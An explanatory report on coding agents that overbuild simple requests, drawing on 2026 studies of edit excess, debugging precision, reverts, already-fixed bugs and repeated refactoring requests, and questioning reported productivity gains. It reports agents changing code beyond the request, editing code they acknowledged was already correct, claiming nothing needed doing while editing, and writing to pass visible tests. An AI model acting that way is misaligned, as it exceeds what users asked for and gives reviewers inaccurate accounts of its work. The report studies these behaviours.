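# Why coding agents overbuild simple requests, and whether reported productivity gains from them hold up

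## What a coding agent does with a request, and what is being claimed

A coding agent is a language model that carries out a software task by reading files, editing code and running commands in repeated steps. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two well-known examples. A user types a request in ordinary English, and the agent edits the project's files and writes a short message describing the change. Agents often overbuild, meaning they do more than the request needs. A person who wanted a one-line fix may get back a rewritten function, a new file of tests and a set of checks for failures that nobody has ever seen. Agents and the people who use them also report large time savings, but those reports are hard to verify.

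On its own, a language model only turns text into more text. The harness, the program around the model, lets it act by giving it tools, permissions and standing instructions. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* distinguishes the agent, which is the loop that keeps calling the model, from the harness, which is the software that manages the loop's context, tools and control flow. Strictly speaking, Claude Code and Codex are harnesses, though most people use the names for the whole system.

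### One request through the loop

In its developer documentation, Anthropic traces a small request, "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", through Claude Code. The file's name suggests that it handles logins. A test is a short piece of code that runs other code and checks the result.

Those six words reach the model at the end of a much longer text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists what Codex places before a request: general instructions for the particular model, definitions of the tools, a description of which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, any instructions the user has saved, and a note of the current folder. The saved instructions often include an instruction file, with a name such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which is kept in the repository (the project's code and its history) and which the agent reads at the start of every session. Claude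 Code also inserts its own material, and Anthropic notes in *How Claude Code works* that a rule the user never wrote may have come from there. So when an agent does something nobody asked for, the cause may be in this added text as well as in the wording of the request.

From there the session takes four turns. On the first, the model calls a tool to run the tests. The harness runs them and adds the output, which shows three failures, to the model's input. On the second turn, the model reads the login code and the test file. On the third, it edits `auth.ts` and runs the tests again, and all three pass. On the fourth, it writes a message: "Fixed the auth bug, all three tests pass now." The loop ends because this reply contains no tool call. A larger job goes through the same cycle with dozens of tool calls.

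No step in this cycle checks whether the edit is larger than the request required. On the third turn, the model might have changed one wrong comparison, or it might equally have rewritten the surrounding function, moved some of it into a new helper and added four tests. The three failing tests would have passed either way, and the session would have ended with much the same message. A developer can cap the number of turns or the money spent, but neither cap limits the size of the change. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* explains that, in ordinary use, the loop stops when Claude judges that it has completed the task or needs more context. The closing message is therefore the model's own assessment. Bolin writes that it marks the work as complete from the agent's perspective, and control then returns to the user.

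How much the user sees while the agent works depends on the permission mode. Claude Code can ask before every file edit, or it can explore the code and propose a plan without editing the source files. But in recent versions, terminal sessions start by default in a mode where an automatic classifier reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones. An unneeded helper function is not risky in this sense, so the user may well not see it until the work is done.

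Reasoning effort is a setting for how much a model thinks before and between its actions. The newest Claude models have five levels, from `low` to `max`. According to Anthropic's *Effort*, most Claude models default to `high`, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 default to `medium`. The setting also affects tool calls, so an agent on low effort makes fewer and terser ones. It is a signal, not a strict budget, so a model at a lower level still does some thinking when a problem is hard enough. No level specifies how large the finished change should be.

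### The change and the tests that judge it

The user has to judge the diff, the list of lines that an edit added, removed and changed. Teams usually share the diff as a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues review before it is merged into the main code. An edit is excessive to the extent that it goes beyond the minimal patch, the smallest change that does what the user asked. In the login example, the minimal patch might be a single line.

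An agent can exceed a request in several ways. Over-editing means rewriting existing code beyond what the fix requires, such as renaming variables and reordering a function when only one comparison was wrong. Overengineering means adding abstraction, configuration or layers that the task does not need, such as a general framework for login methods in a program that has one login method. Defensive code (guards, fallbacks, validation and backups) is harder to classify because much of it is worth having. It becomes overbuilding when the failure it protects against cannot happen or the task gives no reason to plan for that failure.

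Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* says that two older models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, tend to overengineer by creating extra files, adding unnecessary abstractions and building in flexibility that nobody requested. The guide still lists scope among the ways the later Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.5 differ from their predecessors.

Tests are the usual way to check whether a change is correct, so it matters whether the agent can see them. In the login example, the agent opened the test file and read it. An agent that can see the tests can write code that satisfies those particular tests and little else, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude sometimes focuses too heavily on passing tests at the expense of a more general solution. To avoid this problem, researchers use hidden tests that the agent cannot see and that run only after it finishes. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark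 of real problems from open-source projects, works this way. Each problem comes with the patch that human developers wrote, known as the reference or gold patch, and an agent passes if its own patch passes the hidden tests.

Passing the hidden tests does not limit a patch's size. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compared agents' patches on SWE-bench Verified with the human-written gold patches and found the agents' consistently longer, even where success rates were high. Length alone does not show that a patch is overbuilt, because the human patch is one solution among several and a longer one may be more careful. The hidden tests cannot distinguish a more careful patch from an overbuilt one, since both would pass.

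Wang and colleagues also describe a problem for everyday users, who rarely have tests ready before they write a request. When the agent writes both the tests and the code, the tests are not independent evidence that the code is right. The user must check both the code and whether the tests match what they intended.

### How capable the agents are in late 2026

None of this means that agents cannot do the work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures their ability by a "time horizon". It pays skilled professionals to carry out software tasks, records how long they take, and fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. It measures how difficult the task is, not how long the agent runs. In May 2026 METR added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier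 AI Models*, the page where it publishes these figures, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), drawing on The Information, reports the headline result that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Engineers have also used agents to rewrite very large programs. In *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic says its strongest public model can work on ambiguous engineering tasks for days.

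The models do less well when success is a matter of judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Earlier METR work found that agents' performance drops substantially when people score the work as a whole instead of relying on an automatic check.

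Two benchmark scores from June 2026 also support this. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, which asks for solutions to real problems in public repositories, and 29.3% on FrontierCode, which holds demanding tasks to production standards. The tasks differ, so the gap is not a clean measure of what tests miss, and stronger models have come out since. But we would expect such a gap if working code is easier to produce than code a team would want to keep. Deciding how much code to write for a small request is largely a judgment about what the team would want to keep.

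### Two questions, and three parties who make claims

Whether an agent did what the user asked and no more is a separate question from whether the reported productivity gain is real. An agent may deliver a perfect one-line fix that the developer could have typed faster by hand, or it may add three hundred unneeded lines to a useful fix and still save the developer an afternoon.

Wang and colleagues formalize the question about scope. They define task alignment as sim(*z_H*, *z_C*), the similarity between the specification the user had in mind (*z_H*) and the one the agent inferred from the instruction (*z_C*). Since *z_H* is in the user's head, somebody has to write it down before anyone can compute the similarity. Another difficulty is that cosine similarity, one of the measures they suggest, is symmetric, so it would not by itself distinguish an agent that did too little from one that did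 too much.

The time a coding agent saves is the counterfactual time, meaning how long the same task would have taken without AI, minus the time it took with the agent, including writing the request, reading the diff and correcting it. A stopwatch can measure the time with the agent, but the counterfactual time is nearly always a guess, because people do not normally do a task twice. Any error in that guess changes the estimated saving by the same amount. If a fix took thirty minutes with an agent, the estimated saving is fifteen minutes if the developer guesses it would have taken forty-five minutes by hand, and ninety minutes if the guess is two hours.

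METR's tasks are an exception because people did most of them, and METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete. But those people were new to the code, as a new hire or a freelancer would be, and the tasks were self-contained, with clear criteria for success. A developer who already knows the project would presumably be faster than they were, so an agent would save less time.

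Claims of productivity come from the agent, from the developer and from the company, and each rests on different evidence.

A coding agent makes claims about its own work. If it says "All three tests pass now," the user can check the test output from earlier in the session or run the tests again. The agent may also say how many hours it saved, but the user can't check that number against the session, which has no record of anyone doing the task without the agent.

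In the software company Atlassian's annual survey of developers, the share who reported saving ten or more hours a week with AI fell from 68% to 26% in a year, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). Only 28% reported noticeably less friction than before AI. The reason for the fall is unclear, since models improved a great deal over the same period. Developers may have lost time to correcting output or learned to estimate their savings more realistically, or the survey may have reached different people. Wang and colleagues cite a survey by Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, in which less experienced developers reported both the highest gains and the most trouble reviewing what agents produce. The developers who report the largest gains may therefore be the least able to see what problems a code change will cause later.

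In April 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said AI generates 75% of the company's new code. The Decoder reported in *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* that the share had been 25% in October 2024 and 50% by fall 2025, and that human developers review the code. Pichai also said agents and engineers had completed a complex code migration six times faster than a year earlier. Semafor, in *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026), called his claims about time saved "pretty impossible to fact-check".

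The 75% figure has a different weakness, which is that it describes where code came from, and a company could reach that share without producing any more software than before. It is also hard to compare with other shares. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) set it beside Sonar's survey, which used a looser definition and covered an earlier year. Sonar's respondents estimated that AI had generated or "significantly assisted" 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms and found that gains in coding do not fully pass through to software output.

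Overbuilding can inflate every one of these claims. An agent that does more has more to report, and a developer who imagines writing all of it by hand will overestimate the time saved on the original request. A company that counts lines of code, pull requests or AI's share of either counts the extra work as output.

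## Measuring how much of a change was needed

An edit is necessary if undoing it breaks something the user asked for. A reviewer can check this by undoing one edit and rerunning the tests. If they still pass, the task probably did not need that edit, though tests rarely cover everything a program does.

### A one-line fix that came back as 25 lines

Suppose a function adds up a shop's daily sales and always leaves out the last day:

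```python
def total_sales(sales):
    total = 0
    for i in range(len(sales) - 1):
        total += sales[i]
    return total
```

The loop stops one step early, and deleting `- 1` fixes it, so the minimal patch changes one line. An agent returns a patch that passes every test but changes 25 lines. (A diff shows an altered line twice, as removed and as added, but here it counts once.) One of the 25 lines corrects the loop bound. The other 24 check that `sales` is a list, log a warning if it is empty, skip missing values inside the loop, rename `total`, and explain all of this in comments.

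The agent's patch is 25 times the size of the minimal patch. Edit-level precision, the share of edits that were necessary, is 1/25, or 4%. Added complexity compares the control flow of the two finished versions. One common score, cognitive complexity, adds a point for each branch or loop, plus a point for every level of nesting around it. The two checks before the loop add one point each and the check inside the loop adds two, so the agent's version scores four points higher than the minimal fix.

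Each of these measures leaves something out. Size doesn't distinguish waste from a longer but valid repair. Precision counts every line equally, so 24 lines of comments score the same as 24 lines that change how the shop handles money, and 4% could also describe 100 useful lines out of 2,500. Added complexity doesn't count the renaming or the comments. None of the measures shows which line is most likely to cause trouble, the one that makes the new function skip a day with a missing figure and return a total that is too low, where the old function crashed.

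### Four hundred bugs with a known repair

Outside an invented example, it is hard to know what the minimal patch is. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, avoided this problem by breaking working code themselves. They took 400 short Python problems from an existing benchmark, BigCodeBench, each with a correct solution and tests. They put one or two small faults into each solution, such as swapping `<` for `<=`, shifting a loop's range by one or inverting a condition, and kept the problem only if the damaged code failed its tests. The minimal repair is then to undo the damage. This changes a single token (a name, number, operator or bracket) in half of the problems, and never changes more than two lines. The September 2026 paper grew out of an April 2026 blog post, so the two count as one finding.

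To measure edit size, they count the fewest tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn one version of the function into another, and divide by the length of the longer version. This gives a distance *d* between 0 and 1. The excess is what remains after subtracting the part the bug required:

excess = *d*(model's version, damaged code) − *d*(correct version, damaged code)

An excess of zero means the model changed about as much as it had to, and an excess of 0.30 means the edit changed roughly another 30% of the function. The scale stops at 1, so it compresses differences among the worst cases. The averages cover only repairs that pass the tests.

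Each model received the damaged function in a single prompt, with no harness and no tools, so the results describe models and not Claude Code or Codex as a whole. These are the scores of 12 models in their reasoning settings, from the smallest excess to the largest:

| Model | Passed the tests | Excess distance | Added complexity | Excess when told to preserve the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.2% | 0.060 | 0.20 | 0.033 |
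| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.2% | 0.075 | 0.11 | 0.059 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.8% | 0.094 | 0.13 | 0.059 |
| Grok 4.3 | 86.3% | 0.097 | 0.09 | 0.048 |
| GLM 5.1 | 87.5% | 0.100 | 0.13 | 0.070 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 85.8% | 0.145 | 0.05 | 0.071 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 0.145 | 0.50 | 0.077 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 85.0% | 0.149 | 0.54 | 0.079 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 76.3% | 0.265 | 0.92 | 0.218 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.3% | 0.299 | 1.02 | 0.159 |
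| GPT-5.4 | 72.3% | 0.395 | 2.31 | 0.226 |
| GPT-5 | 71.3% | 0.438 | 3.83 | 0.228 |

Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since, so the table is a poor guide to which model to pick today. It does show how much models can differ on the same small job. GPT-5.5 repaired 82% of the functions, but with four times the excess of Claude Opus 4.7. The models that made the largest edits were also among the least likely to pass. In one problem with a one-line fix, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60 to check the input, convert types, handle missing values and resample a curve. Its version passed the same five tests as the one-line fix.

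Neither larger size nor reasoning reliably kept models from changing more code than needed. In one family of open models, the excess rose again between the 14-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter versions. Turning reasoning on reduced the excess in some models and increased it in others.

Adding "but keep as much of the original code as possible" to the request reduced the excess in all 50 model settings. On average, excess distance fell from 0.195 to 0.131, added complexity fell by 26.6%, and the share of repairs that passed rose by 2.3 points. However, GPT-5.5 with the instruction still had about twice the excess of Claude Opus 4.7 without it.

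The excess measure mostly agreed with developers' judgments of which repairs were easier to review. Zhu and colleagues showed three experienced developers 100 pairs of passing repairs with the model names hidden. Where a majority had a preference, they found the repair with the smaller excess easier to review in 94.8% of cases. Added complexity matched their choice in only 72.7%. In a separate audit of 100 repairs with high excess, an annotator found 79 with unnecessary edits, 17 that were valid alternative fixes and 4 that were unclear. So even in a test built to have one known answer, a repair can have high excess because it solves the problem differently, though the 17% figure is rough because it comes from one annotator.

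The researchers then tried to train a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, to make smaller repairs, and tested it on 20 kinds of bug that were not in its training data. When trained to copy minimal repairs, it fixed 93% of the familiar kinds of bug but only 46% of the unfamiliar ones, and its score on LiveCodeBench, a general coding test, fell from 32.6% to 17.7%. Training on the smallest of the model's own successful repairs gave 78.0% on unfamiliar bugs with an excess of 0.107. Preference training, which shows the model a small and a large repair and trains it towards the small one, gave 78.7% and 0.092. Both methods also somewhat reduced the model's general ability. Reinforcement learning, with a reward that shrank as the excess grew, fixed 78.2% with an excess of only 0.050, and the LiveCodeBench score held at 33.2%.

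After reinforcement learning, a 14-billion-parameter model also made smaller edits when fixing real Java bugs. It fixed nearly as many bugs as before, although that was only about one in seven. A model therefore seems able to learn to make smaller edits without becoming worse at programming. Nobody has publicly shown that the same training method works at the scale of the leading models.

### Passing the tests with low precision

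Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, also plant bugs in working programs, but they score each bug separately. Their first set holds 5,751 programs with one to four single-line bugs. To score an answer, they match the model's edits to the bugs. Then, for each bug, they build a version of the program with the model's repair for that bug and the known repairs for all the others. If this version passes the tests, the bug counts as fixed. In its strict form, the scoring is:

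precision = lines the known repairs of the fixed bugs need ÷ lines the model changed

recall = bugs fixed ÷ all bugs

Precision needs to be reported with recall, because a model that fixes only one of four bugs, with a perfect one-line edit, still has a precision of 100%. The published scores on this set also give a model credit for up to two lines more than the known repair, if its own repair needs them. In the sales example, a valid three-line repair among 25 changed lines would therefore score 12% instead of 4%. The one-line repair among 25 changed lines would still score 4%, because it doesn't need the other 24.

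Chai and colleagues told every model to make minimal edits, but precision still varied widely among three models with similar test pass rates. GPT-5.1-Codex passed 76.1% of the programs' tests with a precision of 39.7%, DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking passed 79.0% with a precision of 45.0%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 75.7% with a precision of 71.8%. When the researchers dropped the instruction on a sample of the problems, GPT-5.1-Codex's precision was below 20%.

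Newer models do better. On a second set of bugs, which span several lines and in some cases sit in files from real repositories, GPT-5.1-Codex has a precision of 37.1%, GPT-5.5 has 60.9%, and Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both have 77.8%. Gemini 3.1 Pro also passed 85.1% of the tests, the best rate on that set, so a model doesn't have to give up correctness to be precise.

Chai and colleagues found that giving models three attempts with test feedback raised pass rates but left precision flat or made it worse. A failing test shows that something is wrong but not where, and the models often responded with another broad rewrite. Claude Code, the only commercial harness in the comparison, had a precision of about 50%.

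Two separate teams, Zhu and colleagues and the one that built this benchmark, found that models with similar pass rates can differ greatly in how much they rewrite. But both teams drew on BigCodeBench and used artificial bugs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if one of them had used ordinary maintenance work.

### What the extra code consists of

Wang and colleagues compare agents' patches with human ones on the real issues in SWE-bench Verified. Their bloat ratio is the length of the agent's patch in characters divided by the length of the human one, and they count a patch as bloated if the ratio is above 1.5. For every model they examined, more than 15% of the successful patches were bloated, and the share tended to be higher for newer models. Before measuring, they remove new files, changes to tests and everything that is not Python. This makes the comparison fairer, but it also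 excludes scratch scripts, unrequested test files and written summaries, so a user may well have more to read than the ratio suggests.

They then had two language models, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, label the successful patches that were longer than the human version. A patch could fall into several categories.

| Category | What the longer patch does | Share of longer patches |
|---|---|---|
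| Verbose implementation | Makes the same fix in more code, such as a loop where a built-in function would do | about 60% |
| Scope creep | Changes things the task did not involve, including formatting | 50–65% |
| Overly defensive | Adds checks, error handling or fallbacks | 20–30% |
| Excessive documentation | Adds comments that explain obvious code | 20–30% |
| Overengineered | Adds classes, options or layers for needs nobody has stated | about 10% |

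Most of the excess is wordiness and straying from the task. Overengineering has the smallest share, which matters for a reviewer who mostly looks for needless frameworks. However, both judges had instructions to assume that the human patch was minimal and optimal, and to name at least one category every time. Their labels can therefore be used to sort the excess into kinds, but not to establish that a given longer patch was excessive.

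Zhu and colleagues report a much higher figure for defensive code, 64%, but it covers only 530 repairs with very high excess. Defensive additions become more common as the excess grows, from about 14% among repairs with slight excess. Of the 530 repairs, 63% solved the whole problem again with a new approach instead of patching the original solution, and 35% changed what the function returned or did to other data.

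That last group matters more than length. Wang and colleagues asked the same two judges whether patches that had passed their hidden tests behaved differently from the human ones, and both judges said yes for 57% of them. Some of these differences come from issue descriptions that allow more than one reasonable reading. But the judges marked more than 10% of the patches as containing changes in behaviour unrelated to the issue.

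### Agent code that people took back out

A revert, a change that undoes an earlier one, is a different kind of evidence because somebody thought the code was worth removing. In *When AI Code Doesn’t Stick*, Oukay, Begoug and colleagues (2026) searched 33,580 pull requests by five coding agents and found at least one revert in 2.66% of them. The rate ranged from 0.7% for OpenAI's Codex to 7.6% for GitHub Copilot. They also read 500 reverts by hand and sorted them by cause. The most common category was unintended side effects and overengineering (22.33%), followed by functional incorrectness (22.13%), code quality (17.71%) and trouble with dependencies, the outside packages a project relies on (12.47%).

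Oukay and colleagues conclude that agents struggle more with scope and context than with plain defects, but the top category leads by only about one revert in 500. That category also combines overengineering with side effects, which even a small, necessary edit can have, so overengineering alone must account for less than 22% of reverts. A safer reading is that agent code is often reverted for doing too much, about as often as for being wrong.

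Reverts of human code are rare too. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) finds that developers reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's commits (saved sets of changes) and 1.6% of people's. OpenHands, an open-source agent, had a revert rate 34% higher than people's. A low revert rate does not show that an agent avoids overbuilding, because most surplus code, such as a needless helper function, does no visible harm and can stay in a project for years.

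### When the smallest change is the wrong one

Experienced developers will object to treating the minimal patch as the ideal, as this report has done so far. A bug can be a symptom of bad structure that the smallest fix would make worse, and a new feature sometimes fits only after someone tidies the code around it. Zhu and colleagues accept this and exclude feature work and deliberate restructuring from their study.

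*Coding Agents Are Lazy Patchers*, a blog post by the researcher Gabriel Orlanski, describes Claude Opus 4.5 building a circuit simulator in eight stages. At the third stage, the agent wrote a 65-line function to read numbers. At the fourth, it needed to read numbers with an unknown digit, so it wrote a 75-line near-copy. One function with an extra option would have saved more than 60 lines. None of the later requests required merging the two functions, and the agent never did. The file grew from 627 lines to 5,204.

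Orlanski's benchmark grew out of the same work, so the post is an early look at the same evidence. Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, set 36 such problems with 196 stages in total. At every stage the agent gets a new specification and its own earlier code, with no tests to look at. The researchers track two quantities. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Structural erosion is about whether complexity piles up in a few big functions. They give each function a mass,

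mass = number of independent paths through the function × √(lines of code),

and erosion is the share of the total mass that sits in functions with more than ten paths.

Erosion rose during 77% of the runs and verbosity during 75.5%. On average, agents' code had an erosion of 0.68 and a verbosity of 0.44. In 473 human-written Python projects, the averages were 0.34 and 0.19, and erosion rose over time in 53% of the projects. The setting may explain part of the difference, since an agent told only to solve the current problem has little reason to tidy up, while people who maintain a project know they will have to come back to it.

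The ranking of models partly reverses here. GPT-5.5 has the lowest erosion of the 15 models, 0.49, and the lowest verbosity, 0.32. Claude Opus 4.7, which barely touches surrounding code when it fixes a bug, scores 0.76 for erosion and 0.48 for verbosity. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 differ in the same direction. No experiment has tested whether the willingness to rewrite that spoils a one-line fix also keeps a growing program in order, and four models are a small sample. The scores do show that one kind of task is not enough to judge a model's tidiness in general.

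When Orlanski and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a list of bad coding habits to avoid, the erosion of its code fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of stages at which it passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Across the three models they tried, such prompts lowered initial erosion and verbosity but mostly did not stop them from rising from stage to stage.

The right measure therefore depends on the request. If someone reports a wrong total, it is fair to compare the agent's change with a one-line fix, and 24 extra lines need a reason. If someone asks for the fourth feature in a row, the size of the diff is a poor measure, and it makes more sense to check whether the agent copied a function it could have extended, or added a tenth branch to one that already had nine. When a cleanup seems worthwhile, the agent can put it in a separate pull request. The reviewer can then compare the fix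 with the minimal patch, judge the cleanup by whether it leaves the code simpler, and reject either one and still accept the other.

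## Judging whether the agent should have stopped sooner or changed nothing

Sometimes a coding agent should change nothing. A bug report may describe a fault that a colleague fixed last week, or a user may ask the agent to clean up code that is already clean. In other sessions a change is needed, but the agent finishes it halfway through the session and keeps working. A reviewer can't see either problem in the final diff without knowing what state the code was in before the agent began or after each of its steps. In 2026, three teams of researchers set up experiments in which they had this information.

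### Two hundred bugs that somebody had already fixed

*Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) introduces FixedBench, a set of 200 randomly chosen issues from SWE-bench Verified with the human-written fix already applied to each repository. The agent receives the original bug report, and the right response is to leave the code alone. This situation is common because bug trackers are full of duplicate and outdated reports. Agents could add tests, comments and documentation without penalty, but any other changed line counted as a failure. The abstention rate is the share of issues on which the agent made no such change.

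In the main condition, the agent had only the issue text, a working environment, and the project's history, in which the latest entry was the fix. Five models, running in harnesses such as Claude Code and Codex, changed the working code in 35 to 65% of cases. Signs that the bug was already fixed reduced these unnecessary changes but did not eliminate them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 left the code unchanged in 65.0% of cases, and this rose to 72.7% when the repository also contained a correct test for the issue. The rate fell to 50.0% when the researchers removed the history and left the agent to set up its own environment.

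These rates count edits whether or not they did any damage. Gloaguen and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.4, label what Sonnet 4.6 did in each run. In 87.1% of the runs with needless edits, Sonnet had fixed a similar problem instead of the reported one, and in 47.1% it had made an edit with no effect on behaviour. A run could have both labels, and GPT-5.4 gave the second more readily than people did. A few of the fixes to similar problems may have been useful, but a reviewer would still have had to work out why a report about one fault had produced a patch for another.

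*Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) reports a smaller test of the same kind, with four models, a minimal harness and ten tasks, each repeated five times. Every model edited code that was already correct in 60 to 90% of its runs. The tasks also came from SWE-bench Verified, so the result is only partly independent confirmation.

### Why "reproduce it first" was not enough

To reproduce a bug is to make it happen, for example by running the input that the report complains about. An agent that tries this and sees correct output has good evidence that there is nothing to fix, so asking for it looks like an obvious remedy. Gloaguen and colleagues compared four prompts on the already-fixed issues:

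| Prompt | What it adds to the bug report | Sonnet 4.6 left the code alone | GPT-5.4 mini left the code alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue | Nothing | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit | A request to edit the codebase to address the task | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce | First reproduce the issue, then fix it and check the fix | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Abstain or fix | First reproduce the issue; if it is gone, report that and change nothing; otherwise fix it and check the fix | 80.5% | 88.5% |

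The "reproduce" prompt didn't improve Sonnet 4.6's results and made GPT-5.4 mini's worse, but it did change how Sonnet 4.6 worked. The share of runs in which Sonnet 4.6 reproduced the issue before editing rose from 42.5% to 70.0%, and the share in which it acknowledged that the bug was already fixed rose from 68.0% to 79.5%. With "abstain or fix", it acknowledged this about as often, in 81.0% of runs, but it left the code alone in 80.5% of runs, compared with 65.5% under "reproduce". So in at least 14% of the "reproduce" runs, it acknowledged that the bug was gone and edited the code anyway.

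The prompts' wording explains much of this. The "reproduce" prompt orders the agent to fix the issue after the reproduction step, whatever the reproduction shows. The "abstain or fix" prompt makes that order conditional and includes an instruction for the other case. Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that an agent has to be told that changing nothing counts as success. GPT-5.4 mini did better with the bare issue than with "reproduce", which fits their conclusion because the bare issue doesn't order a fix.

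Giving agents an explicit way to stop also helped when they could not finish a task alone. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, gave agents repair tasks that required outside help because of obstacles such as a read-only source folder. The agents had usually seen enough to know this within eight steps, but 34.0% of runs continued until they had used up their 80-step budget. Adding a tool for handing the problem to a person, with instructions to use it, cut that share to 6.7%. Agents could already stop honestly without the tool by reporting their work as unverified. The tool also led to a few premature handoffs, including ten over a temporary fault that a retry would have cleared.

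More reasoning effort made little difference. On the bare issue, GPT-5.4 mini's abstention rate rose from 61.5% at low effort to 65.8% at extra high, which is within the margin of error of about seven points. "Abstain or fix" changed the same model's rate by 28 points.

A drawback of the "abstain or fix" prompt is that agents more often leave partly fixed bugs alone. Gloaguen and colleagues tested this on 150 issues for which a weak model, GPT-5 nano, had written a patch that failed the hidden tests. They applied the failed patch and gave the agent the original issue, so the code still needed changes. Given only the issue, Sonnet 4.6 wrongly left the code alone 70.7% of the time and GPT-5.4 mini 77.3%. With the "abstain or fix" prompt, those rates rose to 81.3% and 93.6%. Successful repairs fell from 8.7% to 6.0% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 5.3% to 2.9% for GPT-5.4 mini, though drops that small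 could be chance.

Most of the harm here came from the bad patch, not the prompt. These were hard bugs, but without the bad patch the two models fixed about a quarter of them. Presumably the patch often made the example in the bug report work, so an agent that tried only that example saw nothing wrong. On ordinary unfixed bugs, the "abstain or fix" prompt did no measurable harm. A user who knows that someone has already tried to fix the bug should therefore tell the agent, and should ask it to try more than the one example before accepting "already fixed" as an answer.

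### Ten requests to clean up clean code

Refactoring means restructuring code without changing what it does, and a request for it has no natural end. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues, 2026) used such requests to test whether agents would ever decline. The study used 60 small Java projects that left little to improve: 50 single-file reference implementations of standard algorithms and 10 highly graded pieces of student coursework. Five models worked on every project, three in Codex and two in Claude Code. Another language model played the user and asked for more refactoring ten times in a row, but was not allowed to say what to change, where or why.

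Most of the measurable improvement came in the first turn. Complexity and code checker warnings dropped sharply and then levelled off, while later turns added code and made the classes depend more on each other. So one cleanup pass was defensible, but the agent should have stopped after that. Of the 3,000 turns, 454 ended without an edit.

Three of the measures in the study describe stopping. Churn in a turn is the number of lines added, deleted or edited, divided by the number of lines in the original project. The first stop, *t\**, is the first turn in which the agent changes nothing, or turn 10 if there is no such turn. Then:

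S1, churn before the first stop = total churn in turns 1 to *t\**

S2, editing after the first stop = total churn in turns *t\** + 1 to 10

S3, editing while saying nothing needs doing = turns with both a stop claim and an edit ÷ all turns with a stop claim

Suppose an agent starts with a 100-line program. It changes 80 lines in the first turn, 40 in the second and none in the third, where it says the code is fine. In the fourth turn it says so again but changes 30 lines, and it declines to make changes in the remaining six turns. S1 is 1.2, S2 is 0.3, and S3 is one turn in eight, or 12.5%.

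On the algorithm programs, Claude Opus 4.8 stopped earliest, on average just after the third turn. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stopped around the fifth, and the three GPT models mostly stopped near the tenth or not at all. S1, the number of lines changed divided by the number the program started with, ranged from 8.2 for Sonnet 4.6 to 31.0 for GPT-5.4. On the larger coursework projects, it ranged only from 0.47 to 0.88.

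Stopping early did not reliably mean changing less code. After its first stop, Opus 4.8 resumed editing and added another 6.7 program lengths of churn, the most of any model. Its total churn over the ten turns (S1 plus S2) was about 16 program lengths, compared with about 10 for GPT-5.5, which hardly ever stopped but made smaller changes.

The S3 figures look worse but deserve less trust. Opus 4.8 edited the code in 24.3% of the turns in which it claimed there was nothing to do on the algorithms, and in 71.7% on the coursework. But Jiang and colleagues identified these stop claims with a keyword search, and its published accuracy implies that it flagged roughly 600 turns, about 170 of which included edits. They treat those 170 as the search's mistakes when they report its precision and as contradictions when they report S3. Some must be real contradictions, but others may be turns in which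 the agent wrote that most of the code was fine and then changed the rest. The lower rates for the GPT models, 4 to 16% on the algorithms, are hard to compare with these. GPT-5.4 never stopped before the last turn on the algorithms, so by the formula nearly all of its stop claims should have counted as contradictions. The 16% probably includes runs with no stop claim, counted as zeros.

A fair objection to the whole design is that the user asked for changes ten times and the agent made them. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated user is deliberately demanding and represents a worst case, not a typical session. They also varied the conditions in smaller tests. GPT-5.5 kept editing a binary search program at every effort setting, and at higher settings it more often undid and redid its own work. Concrete directions like those an experienced developer would give increased the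 churn before the agent first stopped. In large open-source projects, the edits were a smaller share of the code, but the agent still changed thousands of lines in single turns. These results show that asking "can you improve this further?" is a bad way to find out whether code needs improving, because the agent will nearly always change something. They don't show that an agent will rewrite a clean program after one polite request.

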